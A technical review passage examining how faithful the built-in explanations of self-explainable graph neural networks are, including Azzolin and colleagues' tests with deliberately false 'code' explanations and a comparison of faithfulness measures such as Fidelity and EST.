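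DIR's attention network scores a graph's edges, and the top-scoring ones become the explanation, as *Let Invariant Rationale Discovery Inspire Graph Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes. The share of edges kept is fixed in advance and is the same for every graph. At 25%, a molecule with 20 bonds gets an explanation of 5 bonds and one with 40 gets 10, even if a single bond determines the label in each. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced DIR to find explanations that stay informative when the rest of the graph changes. The loss is the average prediction error across such changes plus the variance of that error.

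### The argument for joint training

The basic argument for all these models is that the classifier receives only the masked graph, so whatever it uses must be in the explanation. Miao and colleagues also argue that the frozen model behind a post-hoc explainer may predict poorly on subgraphs, in which case its predictions give little guidance for optimising the explanation. They add that a more aggressive search can find edges that lower the loss by chance.

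On BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's loss stayed high and its explanations were poor. On Mutag, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations in the first 5 to 10 passes through the data, but the explanations then became much worse as the loss kept falling. Without a planted explanation to compare against, a user wouldn't know when to stop training. The results also varied widely between ten pre-trained models, even though all ten were accurate. GSAT improved on earlier methods by up to 20% in AUROC and up to 5% in accuracy.

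This is good evidence that joint training helps find patterns that predict the label, which is what Miao and colleagues want for scientific data. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, because if the ten accurate models relied on different edges, a faithful explainer should have produced ten different explanations.

### How much of the graph gets through

When the mask is soft, "only the masked graph" can still include most of the graph. The table gives the average mask value that Tai and colleagues measured for GIN models on two sets of molecules, along with the AUROC and Fidelity− (lower is better).

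| Model | Mean mask value, Mutagenicity | AUROC | Fidelity− | Mean mask value, Benzene | AUROC | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.89 | 0.917 | 0.4% | 0.64 | 0.835 | 2.1% |
| CAL | 0.73 | 0.964 | 2.1% | 0.61 | 0.776 | 5.0% |
| GSAT | 0.44 | 0.990 | 1.1% | 0.57 | 0.907 | 1.8% |
| SMGNN | 0.21 | 0.981 | 1.7% | 0.47 | 0.844 | 2.1% |

(Tai and colleagues label the first row GAT, but in the design they describe, the mask values don't have to add up to 1 across a node's neighbours.)

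On Mutagenicity, the model without a penalty looks the most sufficient because its mask removes almost nothing. A user who saw only its ten darkest edges could not tell that the other edges reached the classifier at nearly full strength. CAL departs even further from the basic argument because, in the version that Tai and colleagues tested, its final prediction comes from a classifier that effectively receives the full graph.

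A low average mask value also doesn't guarantee that a few edges supply most of the input. If 3 edges have a mask value of 1 and 57 have a value of 0.1, the 57 together contribute 5.7 messages' worth of input, almost twice as much as the other 3. A classifier trained with the mask can also learn to compensate for it. In a network that only adds up messages, dividing every mask value by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten leaves the prediction unchanged and cuts SMGNN's penalty by 90%. Kubo and colleagues froze their model for a similar reason.

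Sampling edges during training makes this trick harder, because an edge with a value of 0.1 is then usually missing altogether. But the classifier can still estimate how many edges the original graph had. If harmful molecules have 60 edges and safe ones have 40, and GSAT keeps each edge with a probability of 0.7, the classifier receives about 42 edges from a harmful molecule and 28 from a safe one, with a standard deviation of 3 to 4. A cut-off between 34 and 35 edges would be right about 98% of the time. Every edge would have the score of an unimportant edge and the penalty would be zero, even though the model was counting edges. Miao and colleagues prove that GSAT excludes such spurious patterns, but only under certain assumptions about the data.

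Switching from sampled subgraphs to a soft mask at test time causes a further mismatch. In *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) compare a model's average prediction over sampled subgraphs with its prediction from the soft mask. The two can differ greatly even in a linear network. If a message crosses the same edge twice and the edge has a value of 0.5, sampling lets the message through half the time, but the soft mask multiplies it by 0.5 twice and leaves a quarter. They argue that this gap makes the extracted subgraphs worse. Their model, GMT, approximates the sampled average more closely and did up to 10% better in both interpretability and generalisation across 12 benchmarks. This improvement supports their argument, though interpretability is again measured largely by agreement with planted explanations.

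### Built-in explanations against random subgraphs

Christiansen and colleagues compared built-in explanations with random subgraphs of the same size. One of their models, GISST, learns edge and feature scores under a sparsity penalty, so it is the closest to the models above. They averaged five runs on each dataset:

| Dataset | Fidelity−, GISST (lower is better) | Fidelity−, random | Fidelity+, GISST (higher is better) | Fidelity+, random |
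|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP (molecules) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| BAMultiShapes | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

GISST's explanations were more sufficient than random ones on three datasets and less sufficient on BBBP. They were clearly more necessary than random ones only on MUTAG. Several of these differences could be noise, since the standard deviations were as high as 0.25.

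Another of their models, PIGNN+P, compares parts of a graph with learned examples called prototypes. It classified every BA-2Motifs graph correctly, but deleting its explanation affected only 1% of predictions, while deleting a random subgraph affected 50%. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that such models may be faithful to their prototypes but lose that faithfulness when they translate prototypes into edges. That could explain PIGNN+P's result but not GISST's.

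For GISST, a likely cause is that the method converts soft scores into a hard subgraph. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that connect a set number of nodes, and the resulting subgraph differs from the input the classifier received. Another complication, for any self-explainable GNN, is that the extractor masks the explanation again if a tester runs the whole model on it, so an edge with a value of 0.5 might end up at 0.25.

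*Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations of whole classes by masking the patterns that a model ranks highest for each class. Two prototype-based models, ProtGNN and PGIB, did not give faithful explanations by this standard, and the paper's own model, GraphOracle, did better. GraphOracle penalises the entropy of its class predictions for small subgraphs, which pushes each subgraph towards a single class. This makes the explanations more distinct, but it may also assign a class to a subgraph that is evidence for none.

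### Spare budget and redundant edges

Training the same architecture from different random starting points can produce very different masks. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, trace this to weak penalties that leave redundant edges in the explanation. Penalties tend to be weak because one value of $\beta$ has to serve every graph, and a value that allows a large explanation in one graph allows redundant edges in a graph that needs only a small one. Developers also choose $\beta$ by the model's accuracy on validation data, which redundant edges may not reduce. Combining the masks of several models reduces the problem, but using five models takes about five times as much computation, and the combined mask no longer describes any one of them.

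Even one trained model can give two explanations for the same graph. A tester can apply the model's mask to the graph and run the model again on the result. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the second mask often differed from the first, mainly on edges outside the planted explanation. The direct cause is that the extractor computes its scores from node vectors, and weakening some messages changes those vectors.

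Tai and colleagues propose three kinds of edge in their later paper to explain why only some scores move. Some edges have a stable signal that they are important, some have a stable signal that they are unimportant, and the rest get a score that depends on their surroundings. The penalty sets an explanation budget, which is the total of all mask values. With 60 edges and an average mask value of 0.55, the budget is 33. If 12 edges matter and each gets a 1, the other 48 share the remaining 21, an average of about 0.44 each. A tighter budget should push unimportant edges towards 0 first, and eventually the important edges should lose their stable scores too.

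The formal result adds little to this picture. It states that the budget $K$ holds with probability at least $q$ if

$$K\ge |E_p|\mu_p+|E_n|\mu_n+|E_c|\Big(\mu_c+\tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\Big)$$

where $E_p$, $E_n$ and $E_c$ are the important, unimportant and context-driven edges, and each $\mu$ is an average score. For $q = 0.8$, the square root is 2, so the formula allows more than 1 for every context-driven edge. No mask value can exceed 1 anyway.

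Tai and colleagues trained SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with different penalty weights and measured how closely changes in an edge's score followed changes in neighbouring edges' scores. With a weak penalty, important edges' scores stayed largely stable and accuracy was 95% to 97%. At a weight of 0.5, accuracy fell to about 93%, and important edges' scores depended much more on neighbouring edges. At a weight of 1, accuracy was 81%, and important edges' scores could be more sensitive to neighbouring edges than unimportant edges' scores were.

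This fits the account, but neighbouring scores would tend to move together anyway because the extractor computes them from shared node vectors. Tai and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the three kinds of edge indirectly and don't prove the cause.

They attribute the loss of accuracy to a budget too small for the task. However, guessing between two classes gives a loss of 0.69, while a perfect prediction from a fifth of the edges gives a total loss of only 0.2 at a penalty weight of 1. The small explanation is still the better solution, so training may have failed to find it. Elsewhere in the paper, SMGNN's accuracy on this dataset averages 95.5% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 12.5, which is what nine nearly perfect runs and one at about 58% would produce.

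### Self-consistency and self-denoising

One remedy is to train the model until the two masks agree. The 2026 self-consistency paper fine-tunes the extractor and classifier with a loss equal to the difference between the masks, on the grounds that a faithful explanation should reproduce itself. But a mask that keeps every edge also reproduces itself perfectly. This happened on Mutagenicity with the model that had no size penalty. After fine-tuning, its average mask value was 0.9999, no predictions changed when it received its own explanation, and its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Its explanations were useless despite nearly perfect self-consistency and sufficiency. Adding a size penalty during fine-tuning raised the AUROC to 0.98.

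Self-denoising leaves the trained model alone and lowers the score of each edge whose value changed:

$$\tilde m_e=\max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m_e^{(1)}-m_e^{(2)}|)\,m_e^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $m_e^{(1)}$ and $m_e^{(2)}$ are the edge's values in the first and second masks, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an unimportant edge scores 0.8 in the first mask and 0.3 in the second, while an important edge scores 0.6 in both. With $\eta = 1$, the unimportant edge's score drops to 0.4 and the important edge's stays at 0.6, so the important edge now ranks higher. The same is true for any $\eta$ above 0.5.

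With the GIN architecture, self-denoising raised the AUROC of all four models on all four datasets and increased computation by 4% to 6%. The largest gain was on Benzene, from 0.835 to 0.874, and several gains were below 0.002. With GraphSAGE, however, self-denoising slightly lowered GSAT's AUROC on BA-2Motifs.

The method can't detect an unimportant edge whose score is stable. It can also wrongly penalise an edge that matters only when another path completes a cycle, because that edge's score should change when the path is weakened. Too large an $\eta$ lowers the scores of important edges and reduces accuracy. Tai and colleagues choose $\eta$ by briefly retraining the classifier on the corrected masks and checking its accuracy, but the retrained classifier isn't the one that made the original predictions.

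Faithfulness is the larger problem. If an edge's mask value was 0.8, the classifier received 80% of that edge's message. Reporting the value as 0.4 may bring the explanation closer to the planted one, but it misstates how much of the message the classifier received.

### Penalties on attention weights

Penalties can also act on attention in an ordinary classifier. *Sparse Graph Attention Networks* introduces SGAT, which gives each edge one gate, shared by all layers and heads. The loss includes an L0 penalty, which is a constant times the number of non-zero gates, and training uses a smooth approximation of this count. Shrinking all the gates by the same factor lowers SMGNN's penalty but not the L0 penalty. Instead of using softmax, SGAT divides each gate by the sum of the gates around the receiving node, so a gate of 0 gives an attention weight of exactly 0.

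SGAT removed 50% to 80% of the edges from large graphs such as Reddit, with similar accuracy. On graphs where neighbours mostly belong to different classes, it could remove more than 88% with similar or better accuracy. A removed edge certainly has no influence on this model's prediction, a guarantee that an ordinary attention weight doesn't provide. The weights of the remaining edges are no more informative about their relative importance than before. If SGAT closed the gates of C and D and fully opened those of A, B and the self-loop, A and B would each get a weight of one third, although A's message is four times as large.

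*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* penalises spread-out attention, measured by the entropy of the weights, in models that control teams of three to five simulated robots. The models were tested on three tasks, such as moving through a narrow passage. GNNExplainer had the best Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− scores without the penalty, but attention scored best on all three tasks when the penalty was added. Attention's unfaithfulness also fell consistently with the penalty. Results for GNNExplainer were mixed.

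Of the three attention penalties, this one has the most direct evidence of better faithfulness, but the measure favours concentrated attention because it uses the weights as a soft mask. Suppose five messages, each with a value of 5, get a weight of 0.2 each, so their weighted sum is 5. If the mask scales the messages, as edge masks usually do, the explanation keeps only 1 of that 5 and its complement keeps 4. The explanation therefore looks poor even though the five messages contribute equally. If one message gets all the weight, the explanation keeps all 5 and the complement keeps 0. A test that deleted the same number of edges from both models would avoid this bias.

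The paper's theoretical argument, that lowering entropy increases the distance between the attention mask and its complement, has a similar gap. Changing four weights from 0.25 each to 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 halves the entropy but does not change the distance, which grows only once a weight exceeds one half.

The penalty had little effect on average performance, but with four robots in the narrow passage, the success rate rose from 69% to 100% and the share of runs without collisions between robots fell from 58% to 32%.

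The third approach aims at stability. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, define four conditions for attention weights, which they call FGAI:

- The top-ranked neighbours should largely match those of the original attention model.
- That ranking should survive small changes to the attention weights.
- The predictions should stay close to the original model's.
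- The predictions should also survive small changes to the weights.

The training loss has one term for each condition, and for the second and fourth it searches for the most damaging small change.

FGAI made models much more stable when the graph was changed. After Hu and colleagues added nodes and edges to a graph of Amazon products, a GAT's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell from 0.82 to 0.24. With FGAI, it fell only from 0.87 to 0.86, and the attention weights also changed less.

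But one of FGAI's baselines, a GAT with layer normalisation, was also very stable on a large citation network, where its F1 score was only 0.07. FGAI's first condition preserves the original attention ranking whether or not that ranking was faithful.

Hu and colleagues tested the attention ranking by deleting up to half of the edges. On unaltered graphs, deleting high-attention edges first reduced accuracy more than deleting low-attention edges first, both for FGAI and for the models without it. After an attack, deleting low-attention edges improved the accuracy of the ordinary GAT and GATv2, so those edges clearly affected their predictions. With FGAI, deleting high-attention edges first still did more harm. This supports FGAI's attention as an explanation for attacked graphs, but for unaltered graphs the evidence is mainly that its attention is steadier.

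## Tests with explanations known to be false

When an explanation does well on a test, the tester usually can't tell whether the explanation is right or the test is weak. Using explanations known to be false avoids this problem. Azzolin and colleagues found a way to produce them with self-explainable GNNs in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*. They also found that these models can produce false explanations without anyone intending it.

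### A code made of green and violet nodes

The main example is a graph-classification task with red, blue, green and violet nodes. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise. Every graph also contains exactly one green node and one violet node, both without edges. Since both occur in every graph, neither helps predict the label.

The extractor of a self-explainable GNN can use these two nodes as a code to pass the answer to the classifier. Suppose a graph has 20 red nodes and 30 blue ones.

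1. The extractor compares the two counts and finds more blue nodes.
2. It selects the violet node and drops everything else.
3. The classifier has learned that violet means "positive" and green means "negative", so it predicts "positive".

If there had been at least as many red nodes as blue, the extractor would have selected the green node. This model is right every time, but its explanation is a single violet node that also occurs in every negative graph. The extractor decided the label by comparing the numbers of red and blue nodes, and the explanation leaves this comparison out. Green and violet could swap roles without changing any prediction.

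The basic argument for built-in explanations holds for the classifier here, since the classifier uses nothing outside the explanation, but the model as a whole uses the red and blue nodes.

### The anchor-set theorem

Azzolin and colleagues call the green and violet nodes an anchor set: one node for each class, all of which occur in every graph. Let $z_y$ be the node for class $y$, and let $\phi(G)$ be the correct label of graph $G$. The theorem concerns the extractor and classifier

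$$e(G)=z_{\phi(G)}, \qquad g(z_y)=y$$

The theorem states that this pair achieves the lowest possible expected loss for SMGNN, GSAT, CAL and two relatives of GSAT. Besides the anchor set, it assumes that the graph fully determines the label, that the explanation contains at least one node, and that the extractor is "hard". A hard extractor gives each node a score of either 1 or the value the model gives an irrelevant node, which is 0 in SMGNN and CAL and $r$ in GSAT.

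In the proof, the classifier is always right and fully confident, so the prediction loss is zero. In SMGNN, one selected node adds $\lambda/|V|$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ is the size weight and $|V|$ the number of nodes. No non-empty explanation can add less. Hard scores also have zero entropy, so an entropy penalty adds nothing. In GSAT, nodes with a score of $r$ add nothing and the one selected node adds $\lambda\log(1/r)$, which is again the minimum. CAL has no size penalty. Its classifier for the "trivial" part can give every class the same probability whatever the input, which brings all three terms of the loss to zero.

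The assumption that explanations are never empty matters less than it seems to, because an empty explanation can also encode a class, and it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. In one of the paper's training runs, SMGNN selected the green and violet nodes for negative graphs and nothing for positive ones.

A more serious limit is that the theorem proves only that such a solution exists. For training to reach it, the extractor must be able to work out the label by itself, and gradient descent must find this solution rather than another.

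### Why a size penalty can favour the code

A size penalty doesn't help here, because the false explanations are much smaller than the true ones. For example, a graph might have 52 nodes: 30 red, 20 blue, one green and one violet. Azzolin and colleagues used a size penalty weight of 0.4 for SMGNN on this task.

| Explanation | Size penalty |
|---|---|
| All red and blue nodes | 0.385 |
| 20 of the red nodes | 0.154 |
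| The green node | 0.008 |

The second row is the smallest set of red nodes that determines the label, since there are only 20 blue nodes and a tie counts as negative. With a suitable classifier, all three explanations allow perfect predictions, so the smallest one, the green node, has the lowest total loss. Raising the size weight widens the gap.

A second theorem covers codes made of larger subgraphs, which don't have to occur in every graph. Each class needs its own collection of subgraphs, with no overlap between classes, and every graph must contain at least one subgraph from its class's collection. If none of these subgraphs is larger than the honest explanation, the code's expected loss is no higher than the honest explanation's. In CAL the two losses are equal, because CAL's loss ignores size.

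### Making false explanations on purpose

The theorem suggests a way to create a test set. Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN models to highlight nodes chosen in advance for being irrelevant, while still predicting the correct label. They did this on the red-blue task and three others:

- MNISTsp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of image patches. The chosen nodes were background patches.
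- MUTAG is the larger of the two molecule datasets with that name. The chosen nodes were hydrogen atoms for one class and carbon atoms for the other.
- SST2P contains sentences labelled by sentiment, with one comma and one full stop added to each as isolated nodes. The chosen nodes were these punctuation marks.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the explanations closely matched the chosen nodes (F1 scores of 92% or more). The exception was SMGNN on SST2P, where the test sentences differ from the training sentences. Accuracy never fell by more than about two percentage points compared with normal training. On MNISTsp it rose from 90% to 95% for SMGNN and from 42% to 95% for DIR.

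The same approach can produce explanations that look right but are false. Azzolin and colleagues coloured two corners of each digit image according to its class and trained models to highlight only the digit and its immediate surroundings. The explanations matched this target almost perfectly, so they would have had an excellent AUROC against the digit. But changing the corner colours to those of a different class reduced accuracy from about 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. Blacking out the digit reduced accuracy to about 9%, close to guessing among ten classes. The models depended on both the digit and the colours, but the explanations left out the colours.

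### Which measures reject them

Azzolin and colleagues then applied existing faithfulness measures to the known-false explanations. A sufficiency measure rejects an explanation if any of up to 50 changes outside it alters the prediction. A necessity measure rejects an explanation if a change to it leaves the prediction unchanged. An ideal measure would reject every explanation in this test. The ranges below cover the three models. The last row is the paper's own measure, the extension sufficiency test (EST).

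| Measure | Change to the graph | Red-blue | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity− | Remove everything outside the explanation | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Robust Fidelity− | Remove random edges outside it | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Complement swap | Replace the rest with part of another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Fidelity+ | Remove the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
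| EST | Remove random nodes and edges outside it | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

The complement swap keeps the explanation and takes the rest of the graph from another graph with the same label. In the red-blue task, this replaces one blue majority with another, so the extractor still selects the violet node and the prediction stays the same. Robust Fidelity− fails on this task because it deletes only edges, and the label depends only on the number of nodes.

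Fidelity+ fails for a different reason. The classifier depends on the code, so removing the violet node leaves it unable to predict the class, and the explanation looks necessary. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that measures of necessity can't detect this kind of false explanation. On MUTAG, the explanation for one class consists of carbon atoms, so the test also leaves little of the molecule intact.

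Combining necessity and sufficiency doesn't solve the problem. When the green node is the explanation for a negative graph, keeping only that node leaves no red or blue nodes. The resulting tie keeps the prediction "negative", so the explanation counts as sufficient under Fidelity−. It also counts as necessary under Fidelity+.

A high rejection rate is useful only if the measure also accepts good explanations. To test this, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to highlight everything needed for the prediction, such as all the blue nodes in a positive graph. The complement swap rejected 76% to 93% of these explanations on the red-blue task and 35% to 86% on MNISTsp. In a graph with three blue nodes and two red ones, for example, the blue nodes determine the label. But the swap may replace the two red nodes with 40 from another positive graph, and the model should then change its answer. The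 99% on MUTAG is therefore weak evidence that the swap can detect false explanations. EST rejected only 1% of the same explanations on the red-blue task and 1% to 7% on MNISTsp.

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, an earlier paper by Azzolin and colleagues, proved that for some models and graphs, changing which alterations a faithfulness measure allows can move its value across its whole range. In one experiment, GSAT ranked first of three models when the test only deleted edges, but second when it also swapped complements.

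Fidelity+ and its robust version ignore irrelevant edges in an explanation. To penalise these edges, the earlier paper proposed deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation, based on the average graph size in the dataset. When GSAT's explanations grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, this measure of necessity fell from 54 to 34, while robust Fidelity+ rose slightly from 18 to 21. The measure penalises irrelevant edges, but it doesn't detect codes reliably. It rejected only 44% to 57% of the false explanations on MNISTsp and MUTAG.

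### The extension sufficiency test

EST keeps the explanation $R$ and looks for the worst result among all the graphs between $R$ and the full graph $G$:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the whole model, including the extractor, and $d$ measures how far apart two predictions are. An explanation passes if no intermediate graph changes the prediction. This is the strict version of sufficiency that Azzolin and colleagues took from formal logic in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*.

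Suppose a graph has three red nodes, two blue nodes and one green node, and the explanation is the green node. EST always keeps the green node but may remove two of the red ones. That leaves one red node and two blue ones, so the prediction changes and EST rejects the explanation. If the explanation were the three red nodes, EST would keep all of them. No removal could then produce a blue majority, so the explanation would pass.

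Nobody can try every intermediate graph, so in practice EST samples 50. Each sample keeps each node outside the explanation with a probability of one half, then does the same for the remaining edges. For the green-node explanation, this makes the result depend on how large the red majority is:

| Red and blue nodes | Chance that one sample changes the prediction | Chance that 50 samples expose the explanation |
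|---|---|---|
| 55 and 45 | 14% | over 99% |
| 60 and 40 | 1.8% | 59% |
| 70 and 30 | 0.002% | 0.1% |

All three explanations are equally false, but random sampling almost never detects the last one, because removing half the nodes usually leaves the majority unchanged. This probably explains why EST rejected only about half of the false explanations on the red-blue task. With more samples, its rejection rate for GSAT rose to about 65%, while the other measures stayed below about 17%. A search that removed mostly red nodes would find the change much faster.

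EST can also reject a faithful explanation when removing parts of a graph makes it unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they think it is worse to deceive users with a false explanation. The check with sufficient explanations suggests that the problem is small on the red-blue task and MNISTsp, but they could not run that check on MUTAG, where nobody knows exactly which atoms are sufficient. On MUTAG, EST removes about half the atoms outside the explanation, so it may reject some explanations only because the molecules are broken.

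EST also ignores redundancy, so an explanation that contains the whole graph always passes.

### False explanations without any intent

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the three models without specifying what they should highlight, using settings that encourage small explanations. The table gives the share of explanations that EST rejected. DIR learned too little on two of the datasets for a meaningful test.

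| Dataset | GSAT | SMGNN | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-blue | 59.3% | 86.8% | 70.2% |
| MNISTsp | 2.4% | 99.5% | – |
| MUTAG | 64.5% | 75.2% | – |
| SST2P | 0.0% | 4.3% | 49.5% |

On MNISTsp, GSAT highlighted the digit. SMGNN highlighted background patches but classified 87% of the images correctly. On SST2P, GSAT passed by giving every word a score near 1, so its explanation was the whole sentence. SMGNN's 4.3% on the same dataset is a better result because SMGNN highlighted emotional words. DIR often chose punctuation for negative sentences and common function words for positive ones.

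One GSAT run on the red-blue task produced a code that looks sensible, highlighting roughly one red node in each negative graph and one blue node in each positive graph. A single blue node doesn't show that blue nodes are in the majority, but a reader would probably accept the explanation. EST rejected 58.7% of that run's explanations, while Fidelity− rejected 0.9% and robust Fidelity− rejected none.

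The contrast between SMGNN and GSAT on MNISTsp is partly due to their settings. SMGNN's size weight was 1, which is 100 times its value in the paper's standard runs, while GSAT kept its usual settings. SMGNN's scores also collapsed on this dataset, so Azzolin and colleagues rescaled them for each graph before applying a threshold of 0.5. A background patch may therefore look decisive even if its original score was low, and the classifier may have received information from many other patches with low scores. The highlighted patches are still a poor explanation, but they aren't a clean example of the theorem's one-node code.

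Tai and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on self-inconsistency, attribute the false explanations to overly strong sparsity penalties. This is consistent with SMGNN's results on MNISTsp, but it doesn't fully account for GSAT's one-node explanations on the red-blue task, which GSAT produced with the same settings as in the standard runs. Weakening the penalty also has a drawback, since Tai and colleagues had earlier traced redundant edges to penalties that were too weak.

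Training for self-consistency wouldn't reliably prevent codes either. If the extractor in the original example receives only the green node, red and blue are tied, so it selects the green node again, which makes the false explanation perfectly self-consistent.

Researchers who build text models with similar extractors have known about such codes since at least 2019. One proposed remedy adds a second predictor that predicts the label from whatever the extractor leaves out, and trains the extractor to leave out nothing that helps it do so. In the red-blue task, this would penalise leaving out the red and blue nodes. But it also pushes the extractor to include every redundant clue. Azzolin and colleagues also point out that DIR uses a similar idea and still produced codes.

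*Reconsidering Faithfulness* tried changing the architecture instead. It identified four ways for information from outside the explanation to reach the classifier:

- Scores for irrelevant parts are low but not zero.
- The final pooling step includes nodes outside the explanation.
- The classifier receives the extractor's node vectors, which already contain messages from the whole graph, instead of the original features.
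- Some layers combine information from distant nodes.

Restricting the pooling step to the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Forcing irrelevant scores to zero was riskier and cut GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53% on one dataset with planted motifs. Even with all four routes closed, the extractor could still encode information in its choice of nodes. The paper makes the related point that changes outside the explanation can alter the prediction by leading the extractor to select something else.

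### Post-hoc masks and plain attention

The theorem doesn't apply to post-hoc masks. Ying and colleagues' GNNExplainer leaves the GNN unchanged, so no classifier learns to read a code. Suppose an ordinary GNN computes its score as the number of blue nodes minus the number of red nodes. The violet node contributes nothing, so a size penalty would remove it from a mask over nodes. The mask might keep only one or two blue nodes, which would be an incomplete explanation but a relevant one. PGExplainer trains a network to choose the mask, but it also leaves the GNN unchanged.

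The benchmark results for Fidelity+ don't apply to post-hoc explanations either. If an explainer wrongly highlighted the violet node for this ordinary GNN, removing the node would leave the prediction unchanged, and Fidelity+ would correctly reject the explanation. Robust Fidelity− would still fail to detect the error, because deleting edges doesn't change the node counts.

*Reconsidering Faithfulness* reports a different negative result for ordinary GNNs that are injective, meaning that they give different vectors to inputs that differ in any way they can detect. In such a network, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's prediction is the node's entire neighbourhood, out to as many steps as there are layers, and the only one for a graph's prediction is the whole graph. These explanations are useless because they are the same whatever the network has learned. Under strict faithfulness,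 any change in the predicted probabilities matters, however small, whereas EST was mostly used in these experiments to count changes of class. A small mask on an injective network can therefore preserve the class without being strictly faithful.

The theorem doesn't cover plain attention, which has no separate extractor and uses a softmax that never gives a neighbour a weight of exactly zero. Azzolin and colleagues didn't test attention weights. A deeper GAT could conceivably use a similar code, because a node's vector might already contain the answer after the first layer. If that node had a green and a violet neighbour, it could signal the answer to later layers by giving nearly all its attention to one or the other. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, since the node can pass on the answer in its own vector. A penalty on spread-out attention might make such signals more likely, because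 concentrating on either neighbour would satisfy it.

In slides for a seminar in May 2026, Azzolin and colleagues state that their insights also apply to graph transformers. This should hold for a transformer built from an extractor and a classifier that are trained together, because the proof depends on the loss and not on how messages travel. The claim doesn't follow for the attention weights inside an ordinary graph transformer.
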